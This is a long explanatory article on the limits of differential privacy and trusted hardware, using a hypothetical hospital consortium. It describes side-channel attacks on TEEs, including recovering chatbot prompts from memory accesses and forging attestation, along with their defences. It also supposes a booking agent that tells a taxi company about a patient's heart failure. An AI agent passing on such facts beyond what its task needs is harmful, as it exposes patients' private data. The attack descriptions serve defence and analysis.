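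- Readers of the log. A phone checks that a policy is public, not that it is a good one. It would accept a published policy with a harmful program, and data could flow to that program until a person noticed.
- Settings that the operator supplies at run time. These don't appear in the log, so a reader has to confirm that no value could break the guarantee. In one example policy, the program calculates its own zCDP and stops if the result exceeds 0.58.
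- Private preprocessing. Google can keep secret how a program transforms each user's data, provided it treats each user separately. The DP guarantee can survive this because the later steps limit every user's influence, but the hidden code could still leak through side channels.

The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, though not their contents. Google therefore can't count the extra privacy that comes from an attacker not knowing who was in a batch. Shuffling the uploads verifiably, or fetching more than the program needs, would hide which ones it used and lower the provable privacy budget without adding noise.

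The program is the hardest item to check, because attestation shows which code a TEE loaded but not whether that code is correct. A TEE could run any of the faulty DP libraries that Cebere, Erb and colleagues found and still produce a valid attestation report.

Speed is a minor concern for the hospitals. If their risk model takes a minute to train, even a twentyfold slowdown inside a processor's TEE means 20 minutes, so they could run the whole aggregation and training there without spot checks. They could also build into the attested program a privacy audit that uses invented patients as canaries and has access to every training step. Outsiders would then know that the audit had run as published, and it might detect coding errors that attestation can't.

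## What happens to the guarantee when trusted hardware leaks?

The server's operator owns the machine, so it can time the hospitals' aggregation and training even if all of it runs inside a TEE. If training takes 60 seconds without Ana's record and 61 seconds with it, the operator learns whether she is in the data. The proof of ε = 2 is still correct, because it limits only the probabilities of the totals and models that the program releases, not those of its running time.

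*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition of DP to the attacker's whole view, including any timing and memory activity the attacker can measure. If the released output satisfies ε = 2 and the side channels satisfy ε = 0.5, with independent randomness, the attacker's view satisfies ε = 2.5. If the side channels reveal for certain that Ana is in the data, no finite ε holds for that view, however small the ε proven for the output.

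The noise that protects privacy can itself leak. The time a program takes to draw a random number may depend on the number, so an operator who measures that time may be able to work out the noise and subtract it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes an early design for the Google platform that now trains keyboard models, named noise sampling as a possible target.

### Three workloads on AMD chips

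These TEEs are confidential virtual machines, which run a whole operating system in encrypted memory. The operator still controls the hypervisor, the software that decides when the virtual machine runs and which physical memory it gets, so the operator can track which 4-kilobyte memory pages a program uses and in what order. Measuring the processor's cache narrows this down to 64 bytes. On many AMD chips, the operator can also see when a 16-byte block changes, because the same value at the same address always has the same ciphertext. AMD, Intel and Arm exclude page and cache leakage from their threat models and leave it to application developers.

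Zhang and colleagues built a toolkit that records these traces on AMD's SEV-SNP and tested it on three kinds of program that companies run in confidential machines. They scored most attacks by advantage, a scale on which 0 means the attacker does no better than guessing and 1 means the attacker is always right.

The first kind looks up an entry in a database without letting the server learn which one. An unprotected version from Google's Project Oak revealed which entry was requested through its memory accesses. The team then tested two standard protections: reading the whole database every time, and oblivious RAM (ORAM), which rearranges the data so that the pattern of accesses doesn't depend on the entry. Both worked against an attacker who saw only which memory pages were accessed, limiting the attacker's advantage to 0.03. When the attacker could also see which blocks of ciphertext changed,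 the advantage rose to 0.80 for the full scan and 0.32 for the ORAM. The messaging service Signal wrote that ORAM for an Intel design without this ciphertext channel, so the result doesn't show a weakness in Signal's own service.

The second kind finds items that many people share, such as new words typed on phones, and is the clearest test of DP. The program counts each item, adds noise to the counts, and publishes only the items whose noisy count passes a threshold. In a simplified version, the team entered 99 fake reports of one web address, then one real report of either the same address or a different one. A different address adds an entry to the table of counts, so the program goes through its noise-adding loop twice instead of once. A simple classifier that counted memory pages distinguished the two cases every time (an advantage of 1.0), even though the program's published output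 satisfied DP. Google's full code showed the same kind of dependence on the data.

In a harder test, the target had visited one of 1,000 popular websites. The attacker tried to determine whether the site was among 301 that often suggest a visitor's country or language, and if so, which one it was. The attack always answered the first question correctly. On the second, it closed 44 percent of the gap between the best blind guess and certainty.

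The team's repair uses DP a second time. The program adds a random number of dummy entries to the table, so that the number of loops reveals little about any one real entry. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-9 for the loop count, this takes about 200 dummies on average, which is cheap for a table covering 10,000 people. The advantage of an attacker who sees a leak with a given ε and δ is at most

(e^ε − 1)/2 + δ

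or about 0.05 here. In the noise-adding stage, the measured advantage fell close to the theoretical limit for small ε. In the earlier counting stage it stayed well above the limit, because the attacker could also see how often the program used each individual page. The dummies had made the loop count private, and the attacker was looking at something else.

The third kind of program lets advertisers run their own code on protected user data, inside a sandbox meant to stop it from sending anything out. Zhang and colleagues assumed the code was malicious and the operator was helping it. The code sent data to the operator at 497 kilobits per second, without errors, by changing chosen blocks of its own memory. At that rate, the hospitals' 100,000 records, at a kilobyte each, would leak in about 27 minutes. Secret preprocessing code in an otherwise public program is a much larger risk if it can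 use a channel this fast.

All the tests ran on the team's own machines, with no real users. Recording page accesses made one program about 1,200 times slower, which a watchful client might notice. The attacks on counts require an operator who can insert fake users. An independent gateway between users and the operator would make it hard to steer a chosen person's data to a monitored machine. The maintainers of all three projects acknowledged the problem. AMD has since added a feature that hides ciphertext, but Asad and colleagues note that the channel remains on older chips and wherever the feature is off.

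### Reading prompts on Intel chips

Intel's equivalent, TDX, prevents the operator from reading ciphertext or editing the page tables directly. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) still describes four new ways to follow a program's memory accesses, tested on three generations of Intel's Xeon server processors. Three of them can locate an access to within 64 bytes.

Their main target was a chatbot. Before a language model processes a question, a program splits the text into fragments and looks up a number for each one in a table. Each fragment's entry stays at the same place in memory until the program restarts, so the sequence of places accessed reveals the text. The team observed each of 500 questions once and used another language model to clean up the recovered text. The result was on average 91.5 percent similar to the original for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for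 Google's Gemma 3, and more than half of the questions were recovered exactly. From invented customer profiles, the attack recovered the US Social Security number 91 percent of the time with Llama and almost always with Gemma.

The attacker first needs about six hours to locate the fragments. Moving the model to a protected graphics chip wouldn't help, because the splitting usually happens on the main processor. A lookup table that hides its access pattern removes this leak. In tests it was 52 to 369 times slower, though each lookup still took only microseconds. The team told Intel and several large AI companies in November 2025. Intel's threat model for TDX excludes such side channels.

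This would matter for the hospitals' query interface if doctors could type free-text notes about new patients into it. The hospitals' ε doesn't cover those notes, so a TEE might be the only thing hiding them from the company that hosts the interface.

### Google's repairs to its own platform

*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, March 2026) identifies six channels that a hypothetical insider could use to get around differential privacy on Google's platform. All four researchers work at Google.

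| Channel | Who could observe it | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages between TEEs | Anyone monitoring the network | Random padding, in use in the open-source code |
| Amount of memory in use | Someone with remote access to the host machine | Random resizing, proposed |
| Timing of messages | Anyone monitoring the network | Open problem |
| Which data the program reads or writes | Someone with full control of the host | Open problem |
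| Which instructions it fetches | Someone with full control of the host | Open problem |
| Which stored values change | Someone with full control of the host | Open problem |

The first channel is message length, which encryption does not hide. The platform splits the data among several TEEs, which each count their part and send an encrypted table to another TEE that combines the tables and adds noise. In one example, fake users had already reported five combinations of app and phone type. After one more report, an early version of the code produced a message of 190 bytes if the combination was already in the table and 217 bytes if it was new.

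The defence adds random padding. Let Δ be the most that one person can change the length. The program draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a scale of Δ/ε. As in the repaired record-linkage protocol, it shifts the noise upwards and treats the rare negative results as zero. The shift is

τ = Δ + (Δ/ε) × ln(1/(2δ))

If Δ were 27 bytes, as in the example, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6 would require about 381 bytes of padding on average. The real Δ is larger, and it is finite only because the code limits the length of text entries. The padding doesn't grow with the table, so its relative size halves whenever the number of groups doubles.

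Memory use leaks information because a standard table expands when it reaches a fixed size. An attacker can fill the table with fake entries to just below that size, then watch whether the target's report triggers the expansion. The proposed defence compares a noisy count of entries with a noisy threshold, and always expands the table before it overflows. One person's report can shift the count in only one direction, so the defence needs only half as much noise on each count.

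Both defences have proofs, but the other four channels still have no ε. The platform's published guarantee therefore holds for people who see only the results. No proof limits how much an insider with full control of the host machines could learn from everything they can observe, and the privacy budgets for Google's keyboard models don't cover such an insider either. ORAM could hide which data a program uses, but it would take extra time and memory and wouldn't hide the timing of messages.

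### Forged attestation

Side channels leak information even when the hardware is running the approved code. An operator who can forge an attestation report could instead run ordinary software that saves every record, and still show the hospitals a valid signature for the approved code.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Affected hardware | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access and a device costing under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Leaked, corrupted or replayed memory |
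| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access, control of the operating system and a device costing under $1,000 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Stolen keys, including attestation keys |
| Root seed extraction, 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD EPYC "Milan" processors | Forged reports for any firmware version |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which KU Leuven described as a fundamental flaw in cloud hardware. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affects all systems with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended physical attacks to the newer DDR5. The Hacker News reported that the TEE.fail team took attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, and showed that such keys also undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics chips. Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker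 must also compromise the operating system's kernel. That is a small obstacle for a cloud operator, which already controls the host's software.

AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. SC Media reported the same decision from Intel. The exclusion is reasonable for a tenant who fears hackers or other tenants. But Asad and colleagues observe that the company that physically hosts a machine usually also runs its hypervisor, so the same company is treated as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor and trusted when it hosts the hardware. If the hospitals wanted a TEE because they didn't trust the server's operator, and the operator owns the machine, the vendors have excluded physical attacks by the party the hospitals wanted protection from.

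The 2026 attack needs no physical access. AMD's chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version from a secret seed in the hardware, so that a machine with old, faulty firmware can't be passed off as an updated one. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed from a Milan processor, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every version, so a hospital that insisted on the latest firmware would still accept a forged report.

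AMD published a notice about the first half of the attack in May 2026. Its internal expert saw no need to act on the second half, because it depends on the first, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This offers little reassurance to a customer checking a report, since updating the firmware doesn't make a stolen seed secret again. The hospitals' best response would be to reject reports from that generation of processor.

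Moving the work to a reputable data centre doesn't solve the problem by itself, because standard attestation reports certify the code and the chip but not the location. An operator could rent machines there but run the real workload elsewhere, on a machine it has tampered with. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose tying each report to a second one from a security chip that the cloud provider certifies. They built a prototype on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud. They assume that a provider wouldn't physically attack its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. The scheme would help the hospitals if their server's operator rented from a large provider, but much less if the operator and the provider were the same company.

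### Encryption inside the TEE

Google responds to these weaknesses by not relying on the TEE alone. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system in which the TEE adds up encrypted contributions without ever decrypting an individual's data, and only the total becomes readable.

In a simplified version with two phones, the phones hold the values 5 and 7, add secret keys of 40 and 30, and send the server 45 and 37, which total 82. A small committee of other phones holds information about the keys, and together its members can release the sum of the keys, 70, but neither key separately. For DP, they also subtract noise from this sum. If the noise is 3, they release 67, and the server gets 82 − 67 = 15 instead of the true total of 12. The real protocol uses lattice-based encryption, which relies on the difficulty of problems about regular grids of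 points in many dimensions.

Each phone sends a single message. Google's earlier secure aggregation required phones to stay online for several rounds, which limited its use. The first application is SafetyCore, an Android service that helps phones detect unwanted content. Its developers want to know how often it is right without seeing what it flagged.

The encryption makes a leaky TEE much less dangerous. An operator who watched the memory or forged the attestation report would find encrypted contributions and a noisy total. Adding up lists of the same length takes the same steps whatever the numbers are, so a side channel should reveal little. The TEE is still useful because it shows outsiders which aggregation code is running, which encryption alone doesn't.

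This system is less flexible because it computes only sums. The hospitals could use it, since their server just has to add clipped gradients. A program that has to read each person's data in the TEE, as Google's keyboard training does, could not use it in this form.

### Do both layers have to fail?

Gascón and Raykova argue that data should stay safe even if a TEE's security fails. If an attacker must break both layers, it is tempting to multiply the probabilities. Suppose each layer has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. Multiplying gives 0.25 percent, or one year in 400. But the correct formula is

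Pr[both fail] = Pr[TEE fails] × Pr[encryption fails, given that the TEE has failed]

and the last term equals 5 percent only if the failures are independent. If 2 of each layer's 5 percentage points come from a cause that breaks both, the chance that both fail is about 2.1 percent, more than eight times as high. Better chips and stronger encryption can't bring it below 2 percent, because neither removes the shared cause. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

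The second layer improves protection against the hardware attacks described above because the layers are at least partly independent. A seed stolen from a Milan processor doesn't help anyone solve a lattice problem, and a device on the memory bus can't read a key that never enters the machine.

However, some single failures could defeat both layers. The software on a phone encrypts the data and is also the natural place to check the attestation report, so a faulty or malicious update could send the data unprotected. Malware on the phone could read the data before either layer applies. The aggregation code is another shared point of failure, because attestation would certify a version even if its cryptography contained a mistake.

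The operator could also cause both layers to fail, in a less obvious way. Zhang and colleagues assume that an operator can create fake users. These users could also sit on the committees that guard the keys. Gascón and Raykova don't give the committees' size or say who selects them. Suppose a committee has ten randomly chosen members and all ten must cooperate to reveal one person's key. The chance that the whole committee is fake is 0.1 percent if half of all users are fake, and 35 percent if 90 percent are. But if code inside the TEE makes the random choice, an operator who has broken the TEE can appoint ten fake users and so break the second layer too. An outside body that verified users or chose the committees would remove this dependence, provided it didn't collude with the operator.

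Multiplying the failure probabilities also assumes that failures happen by accident. An insider who has deliberately broken the TEE has a reason to attack the encryption next, and may already have the access needed to do so.

The five hospitals are in a better position than millions of anonymous phones because they know each other and can't easily be faked. If they keep their masked updates and run the server's addition inside a TEE, then even if the TEE fails completely, the operator would see only the masked updates and the noisy totals, which the ε of 2 already covers. The training software is the most likely single cause of both protections failing together. If all five hospitals install the same package to create the masks and check the attestation report, one bad release could disable both protections at every hospital at once. Checking the reports with a separate program from another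 supplier would at least prevent one faulty package from disabling both.

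## Which leaks fall outside all three assessments?

Information about patients can still escape even if the proof is correct, the attack tests find nothing and the attestation report is genuine, because all three results concern only the training run on the hospitals' 100,000 records. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) sorted 321 documented incidents into 12 kinds of risk, including surveillance, secondary use of data and exposure through deepfake pornography. Those three can all occur without anyone extracting a training record.

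### Text from an earlier training stage

Suppose the hospitals replace their risk model with a language model that reads discharge notes. They start with a model that a company has already trained on web text (pretraining), then adapt it to their notes with DP-SGD. Ana had described her heart failure on a patients' forum, and the company included her post in its training text. The hospitals' ε covers her discharge notes but not the post. If the adaptation ignored the notes and returned the original model unchanged, ε would be 0, but the model could still reproduce her post.

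Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, counted the pretraining passages that models still reproduced word for word after being adapted with DP. They worked mainly with Pythia 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data, the Pile, are public. With three of the four adaptation methods, Pythia 1B usually still reproduced more than 460 passages. With the fourth, prefix tuning, the number fell to about 430, but only at the very strict setting of ε = 0.1.

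The benchmark mainly tested whether pretraining also makes the adaptation data easier to detect. The team adapted the model to six datasets. Four came from the same sources as the Pile, including one the model had already seen in pretraining. The other two, chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles, were unlike most of the Pile. The attacker used RMIA with one comparison model, adapted in the same way on a different part of the same data. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

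| Adaptation method | What it trains | Similar data, ε = 8 | Different data, ε = 8 | Similar data, ε = 0.1 | Different data, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | Artificial input placed before each text | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| LoRA | A small add-on with a million parameters | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | The whole model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Head fine-tuning | The last layer | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
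| Average | | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that adaptation data leak more when they resemble the pretraining data, even if the two don't overlap. This holds on average, but most of the difference at ε = 8 comes from prefix tuning, and head fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern. Texts from the pretraining data leaked no more (AUC 0.76) than new texts from the same source (AUC 0.77). This is probably because the attacker had to separate texts that were all in the pretraining data, so the test measured only the leakage added by adaptation.

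The results for ε = 0.1 are harder to accept. If members are chosen at random, a correct guarantee of ε = 0.1 limits the AUC to about 0.525, but nearly all the averages are higher. With full fine-tuning on similar data, making ε 80 times smaller lowered the AUC only from 0.80 to 0.75. Either the software added too little noise or, more probably, the attack was partly detecting something other than membership, such as a difference between the member and non-member texts themselves. Two other tests in the same paper are consistent with the guarantee. An attack that compared the adapted model with the public original had an AUC of about 0.51 at ε = 0.1, and planted canaries ranked no higher than expected by chance. The paper's advice to keep ε below 0.1 therefore needs better evidence than these AUCs.

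Its framework for auditing both stages is more useful to the hospitals. It extends the membership game with a second coin: the first decides whether a text goes into the pretraining data, and the second whether it goes into the adaptation data. From this, Marek and colleagues define four audits:

- Pretraining: the attacker has the original model and guesses the first coin.
- Adaptation: the attacker has the adapted model and guesses the second coin.
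- Joint: the attacker has both models. In one version, the text is in both datasets or in neither, and the attacker guesses which.
- Post-adaptation: the attacker has both models, knows that the text is not in the adaptation data, and guesses the first coin.

If Ana's forum post also appears in her discharge notes, the relevant audit covers both stages together. Pretraining without DP has no finite ε, so the two stages combined have none either. A valid audit of the second stage can give the hospitals a reassuring result without measuring leakage from pretraining.

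### Prompts and retrieved records

The hospitals' ε doesn't cover what doctors type into the query interface either. Several large companies now process such inputs inside TEEs.

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for phones this way. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that a user's data are available to no one else, "including Google". A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address. The phone encrypts the request so that only an approved server inside a TEE can read it, and that server passes it to Google's AI chips, which have comparable protection. In the original design, the system discarded everything at the end of the session.

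Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the service. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 person-days of work and 11 findings, three of them medium risk and none higher. The reviewers concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee. But they found that user data would be safe from outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise, which is a slightly weaker assurance than Google's promise. Google makes the AI chips and runs the central service that decides which servers count as genuine, so it could approve a server that copies the data. Fully encrypted computation could remove this power in theory, but the reviewers estimated that AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks such methods can handle.

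The review did not cover the AMD-based TEE platform or the phone apps that use the service. To check that crashes don't save user data, the reviewers watched by screen share while Google crashed three programs. At that time, only people given internal access by Google could verify which software was running.

Some leaks are left for each app's developer to prevent. The service doesn't pad messages, so an observer can estimate the length of a request and its answer from the encrypted traffic. Timing can also reveal a request's purpose, since a request just after a phone call suggests that the phone is summarising the call. Anderson and colleagues recommend that sensitive apps add their own padding.

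Apple's equivalent, Private Cloud Compute, expanded onto Google's cloud in June 2026. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes a platform that uses Intel's TDX and Nvidia's protected graphics chips, gives administrators no access to a running system, and has open-source host software that outsiders can inspect. Hornetz and colleagues' attack on chatbot questions also targeted TDX, so any defence has to come from the software that Apple and Google run on TDX.

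A third service shows how an attestation report can remain valid while privacy fails. WhatsApp uses TEEs to summarise messages that its owner, Meta, isn't supposed to read. Before the launch, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them severe. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint of its software. A malicious employee could have used one of those files to load a program that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the attestation report. Another flaw let an attacker who broke into one TEE reuse its report indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed both flaws, and resolved or partly resolved 20 of the 28 issues before launch. The remaining eight were minor. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*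 (2025) lists, among the less severe findings, that the phone itself could log sensitive data, which a TEE on the server can't prevent.

Even a perfect service can run an application that leaks data. Suppose the hospitals' interface looks up the five past patients most similar to a new one and adds their notes to the prompt. An outside doctor could ask the model to repeat those notes and get Ana's. The TEE would hide her notes from the hosting company but not from the doctor. The proof of ε = 2 would still hold, because the notes never passed through training, and membership attacks on the trained model would find nothing. GovTech Singapore's *Identifying Privacy Risks* gives similar examples of applications that leak even though the model and its training data are secure, including ones that log everything users type.

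In September 2026 Google announced that Private AI Compute would start keeping context between sessions and across a person's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the service will store this context in encrypted form, with the keys only on the user's devices, and decrypt it briefly inside a TEE when the model needs it. The design is careful, and Google has published results from a new independent audit. But while someone who broke into a TEE under the old design could see only the current session, with memory they might also see whatever the model had retrieved from months of earlier sessions.

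### Agents that pass information on

An AI agent acts for its user by calling tools, such as a calendar or a payment service, and by exchanging messages with other agents. Much of this traffic now uses two open standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent-to-Agent protocol. Elshout (2026) describes the first as connecting an agent to tools and data, and the second as connecting agents to each other.

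Suppose an agent at Ana's hospital books her follow-up appointment and a taxi. It tells the taxi company to take her to "the heart-failure clinic" when "the hospital's east entrance" would have been enough. Ana sees only a message that her taxi is booked. Differential privacy can't prevent this, because a noisy address would send the taxi to the wrong street. Encryption doesn't help, because the company is the intended recipient. An attested TEE would only certify that the approved agent sent the message.

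MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its AI benchmarks, published a draft list of such risks on 1 October 2026. According to *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026), the draft describes 25 ways in which agents can mishandle personal information, grouped into five domains, and a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm. MLCommons warns that agents can compromise privacy "even when their direct responses are secure". It expects agents to practise data minimisation, which means using only the data a task needs, and the taxi message does not meet that standard.

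The list has no scores yet. MLCommons says there is no standard framework for measuring how well agents handle these risks, and it aims to build benchmarks from its draft in 2027. A larger workshop report, Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, is also a research agenda rather than a set of measurements. According to the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), it lists 51 open problems and proposes a "contextual policy engine" that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the engine would judge whether sharing information is appropriate in a given setting. For example, it should let an agent tell a cardiologist, but not a taxi company, about Ana's heart failure.

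The hospitals could test their own agent without waiting for a benchmark. They could put an invented diagnosis into a test patient's file, give the agent 300 independent booking tasks that don't require it, and search every outgoing message for the diagnosis. If it never appeared, they could be 95 percent confident that the agent leaks it in fewer than 1 percent of such tasks. They would need a separate test for attackers who plant instructions in an email that the agent reads.

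### Facts about families and regions

Some leaks remain because differential privacy permits them by design. Suppose the hospitals' model shows that patients from one valley return to hospital twice as often as others. Anyone who knows that Ana lives there can make a better guess about her, even if she has never been a patient.

Defenders of differential privacy think this is the right place to draw the line. The purpose of medical research is to find such patterns, and a definition that prohibited every inference about Ana would prohibit any study that taught doctors something about people like her. Withholding her record wouldn't protect her from the inference, so it makes little sense to count the inference as a harm caused by taking part. Adding enough noise to protect the pattern would also hide nearly everything else. If 3,000 patients come from the valley, giving their shared pattern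 the protection that one record has now would take about 3,000 times as much noise in a simple sum.

The main criticism is that harm doesn't depend on whose record caused it. An insurer that raises premiums across the valley hurts Ana whether or not her record was in the data. GovTech Singapore's *Measuring Privacy Risks* counts deducing a person's health condition as a privacy risk even when nobody identifies that person by name.

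Relatives' records are evidence about each other, so a model can leak information about someone who isn't in its data. Suppose an inherited heart condition affects one person in 500, and each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of having it. Anyone who learns that Ana has the condition can raise their estimate for her daughter from 0.2 to 50 percent. The daughter has never been a patient, so she has no record to withhold and nobody asked for her consent. The limit on what the model reveals about Ana indirectly gives her daughter some protection, but this weakens as more relatives join the data. If a fact shows in four relatives' records instead of one, the highest true positive rate an attacker can achieve at a 1 percent false positive rate rises from 3 to about 30 percent. Pufferfish privacy definitions can account for such links, but only if someone models them beforehand.

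The defence convincingly explains what one mathematical guarantee should cover, but it doesn't settle whether the hospitals should release a particular pattern. Adding more noise is a poor way to protect the valley, but the hospitals could leave postcode out of the model, check that other fields don't reveal it, or bar insurers from using the interface.

### The hospitals' list of exclusions

The hospitals should publish, next to "ε = 2", a list of the leaks that the figure, the attack tests and the attestation report don't cover. Each entry has to name who could learn something and what, if anything, limits the leak, because a general warning that some risks remain would not help Ana.

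| Left out | Who could learn it | What the hospitals should state |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, if they start from an existing model | Anyone who can query the model | Which model they used, and what its maker discloses about the data |
| Details of new patients, and records that the interface retrieves | The hosting company, or a doctor who receives someone else's notes | Who can read each copy, when they delete it, and which records the interface may retrieve |
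| Length and timing of queries | Anyone monitoring the network | Whether the interface pads and delays messages |
| Messages that agents send | Every company, tool or agent that receives one | Which tools the agents may use, and which facts they may pass on |
| Facts about families, regions and whole hospitals | Anyone with the model or the interface | Which patterns they mean to publish, and who may not use them |

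The entries should distinguish a technical limit ("the hosting company cannot read your details") from a promise ("the hosting company has agreed not to read your details"), because the two need different evidence. Judging by NCC Group's review, even Google's Private AI Compute falls somewhere between them. Each entry also needs a date, because services change. A hospital that used Private AI Compute and wrote in November 2025 that the service kept nothing after a session would have to rewrite that line once the new memory went into use.

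## What evidence do regulators and standards bodies ask for?

Suppose the hospitals give their proof, audit results, attestation reports and list of exclusions to outside reviewers. A reviewer who follows the US guidelines would check whether the hospitals can justify ε = 2 and whom that guarantee protects. A European data protection authority would check whether anyone could realistically get personal data about Ana out of the model. The same evidence could therefore satisfy only one of them.

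### NIST's pyramid

NIST published the final version of its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, SP 800-226, in March 2025. Near and Darais built them around a pyramid of factors that a reviewer should examine and a list of "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system. NIST says the changes since the 2023 draft made the language more precise.

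In the draft, Near and Darais explain that each component of the pyramid protects privacy only as well as the components below it allow.

| Part of the pyramid | What a reviewer examines | What the hospitals would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ε, the other parameters and the privacy unit | ε = 2 and δ = 10^-6, for a single record |
| Middle | Algorithms and their correctness, accuracy, bias, side channels, security | Well-tested DP software, what its timing and errors reveal, and how much accuracy the noise costs small groups of patients |
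| Bottom | Access control, query model, threat model, data collection | Who can read the raw records, whom the claim assumes to be honest, and why the model needs each field |

The draft gives only loose guidance on the size of ε. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, where the protection depends heavily on the situation. The hospitals' ε of 2 is just above the conservative range, so a reviewer would need to look at the rest of the pyramid.

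### Three hazards for the hospitals

The hospitals' record-level privacy unit is one hazard. To check whether a unit is adequate, Near and Darais suggest writing down two situations that an attacker would like to tell apart. For example, an insurer might want to know whether Ana was admitted once or twelve times. The two datasets differ by eleven records, so the stated ε of 2 doesn't cover them. Even the hospitals' Gaussian curve would allow an attack with a false positive rate of 1 percent to detect the twelve admissions more than 99 percent of the time.

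The usual remedy is to limit how many records each patient contributes, but a limit that resets periodically is weaker than a limit on the total. If the hospitals kept one record per patient per year, a patient admitted every winter would still add a record each year.

Another hazard is publishing exact figures from the same data. Suppose a hospital's annual report states that it treated three heart-failure patients over 95, all of whom drink. A neighbour who knows that Ana is 96 and was treated there for heart failure learns that she drinks. The model's proof still holds, but no finite ε covers the model and the report together, because removing one of those patients' records is certain to change the exact count. Near and Darais therefore recommend assessing such releases separately.

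Software can also leak through its error messages. Near and Darais describe a malicious analyst who writes a database query that divides by zero only if a particular person is in the data. The hospitals could create the same leak by accident. Suppose their training software calculates body mass index by dividing weight by height squared, and a clerk has entered Ana's height as 0. The program then crashes only when her record is present. If the server's operator knows about the typing error and sees one hospital drop out, the operator learns that Ana is in the data, and the hospitals' ε doesn't cover this leak.

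Near and Darais hoped their guidelines would lead to a standard, so that people who can't assess ε themselves could rely on a certificate. They expected such a standard to set several levels of protection, much as NIST does for online identity checks, and to include software audits and attack tests. The guidelines don't set a pass mark. When the final version came out, NIST scientist Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

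### The Commerce Department's ban on noise

NIST belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which banned differential privacy from some of its publications in June 2026. The directive, DAO 216-26, covers official statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so it doesn't apply to the hospitals or to machine learning models. The two agencies may not add random noise to their figures, but they may round or group them and, as a last resort, withhold some. The Census Bureau used differential privacy in 2020 and had planned to use it in 2030. The ban also covers swapping, an older method that the bureau had used for census publications since 1990.

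Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and a group of co-signatories replied in *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026). They attribute the order to political interest and say that it bypassed legally required procedures. They point to the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, which had objected that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status, even if the census asked about it. This account of the motive comes from the order's opponents.

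Their technical objection is that grouping can make detailed statistics useless and still fail to protect anyone. A variation on one of their examples has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Every published figure covers at least two businesses:

- The two businesses in North Bend have 30 employees.
- The two breweries have 50.
- North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company, which are publicly owned, have 40.
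- All four businesses have 100.

The first two figures add up to 80. That sum counts North Bend's brewery twice and the two privately owned businesses, which have 100 − 40 = 60 employees, once each. The brewery must therefore have (80 − 60) / 2 = 10 employees. The Census Bureau reconstructed millions of people's details from its own 2010 tables, which suggests that this danger is real for detailed statistics.

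### The European test for an anonymous model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about someone who can be identified, but not to anonymous information. If the hospitals could show that their model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR wouldn't cover its operation. The GDPR would still cover the training and the new patients' details that doctors type in.

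The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The Board answered that it isn't, and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

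- that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- that someone obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident

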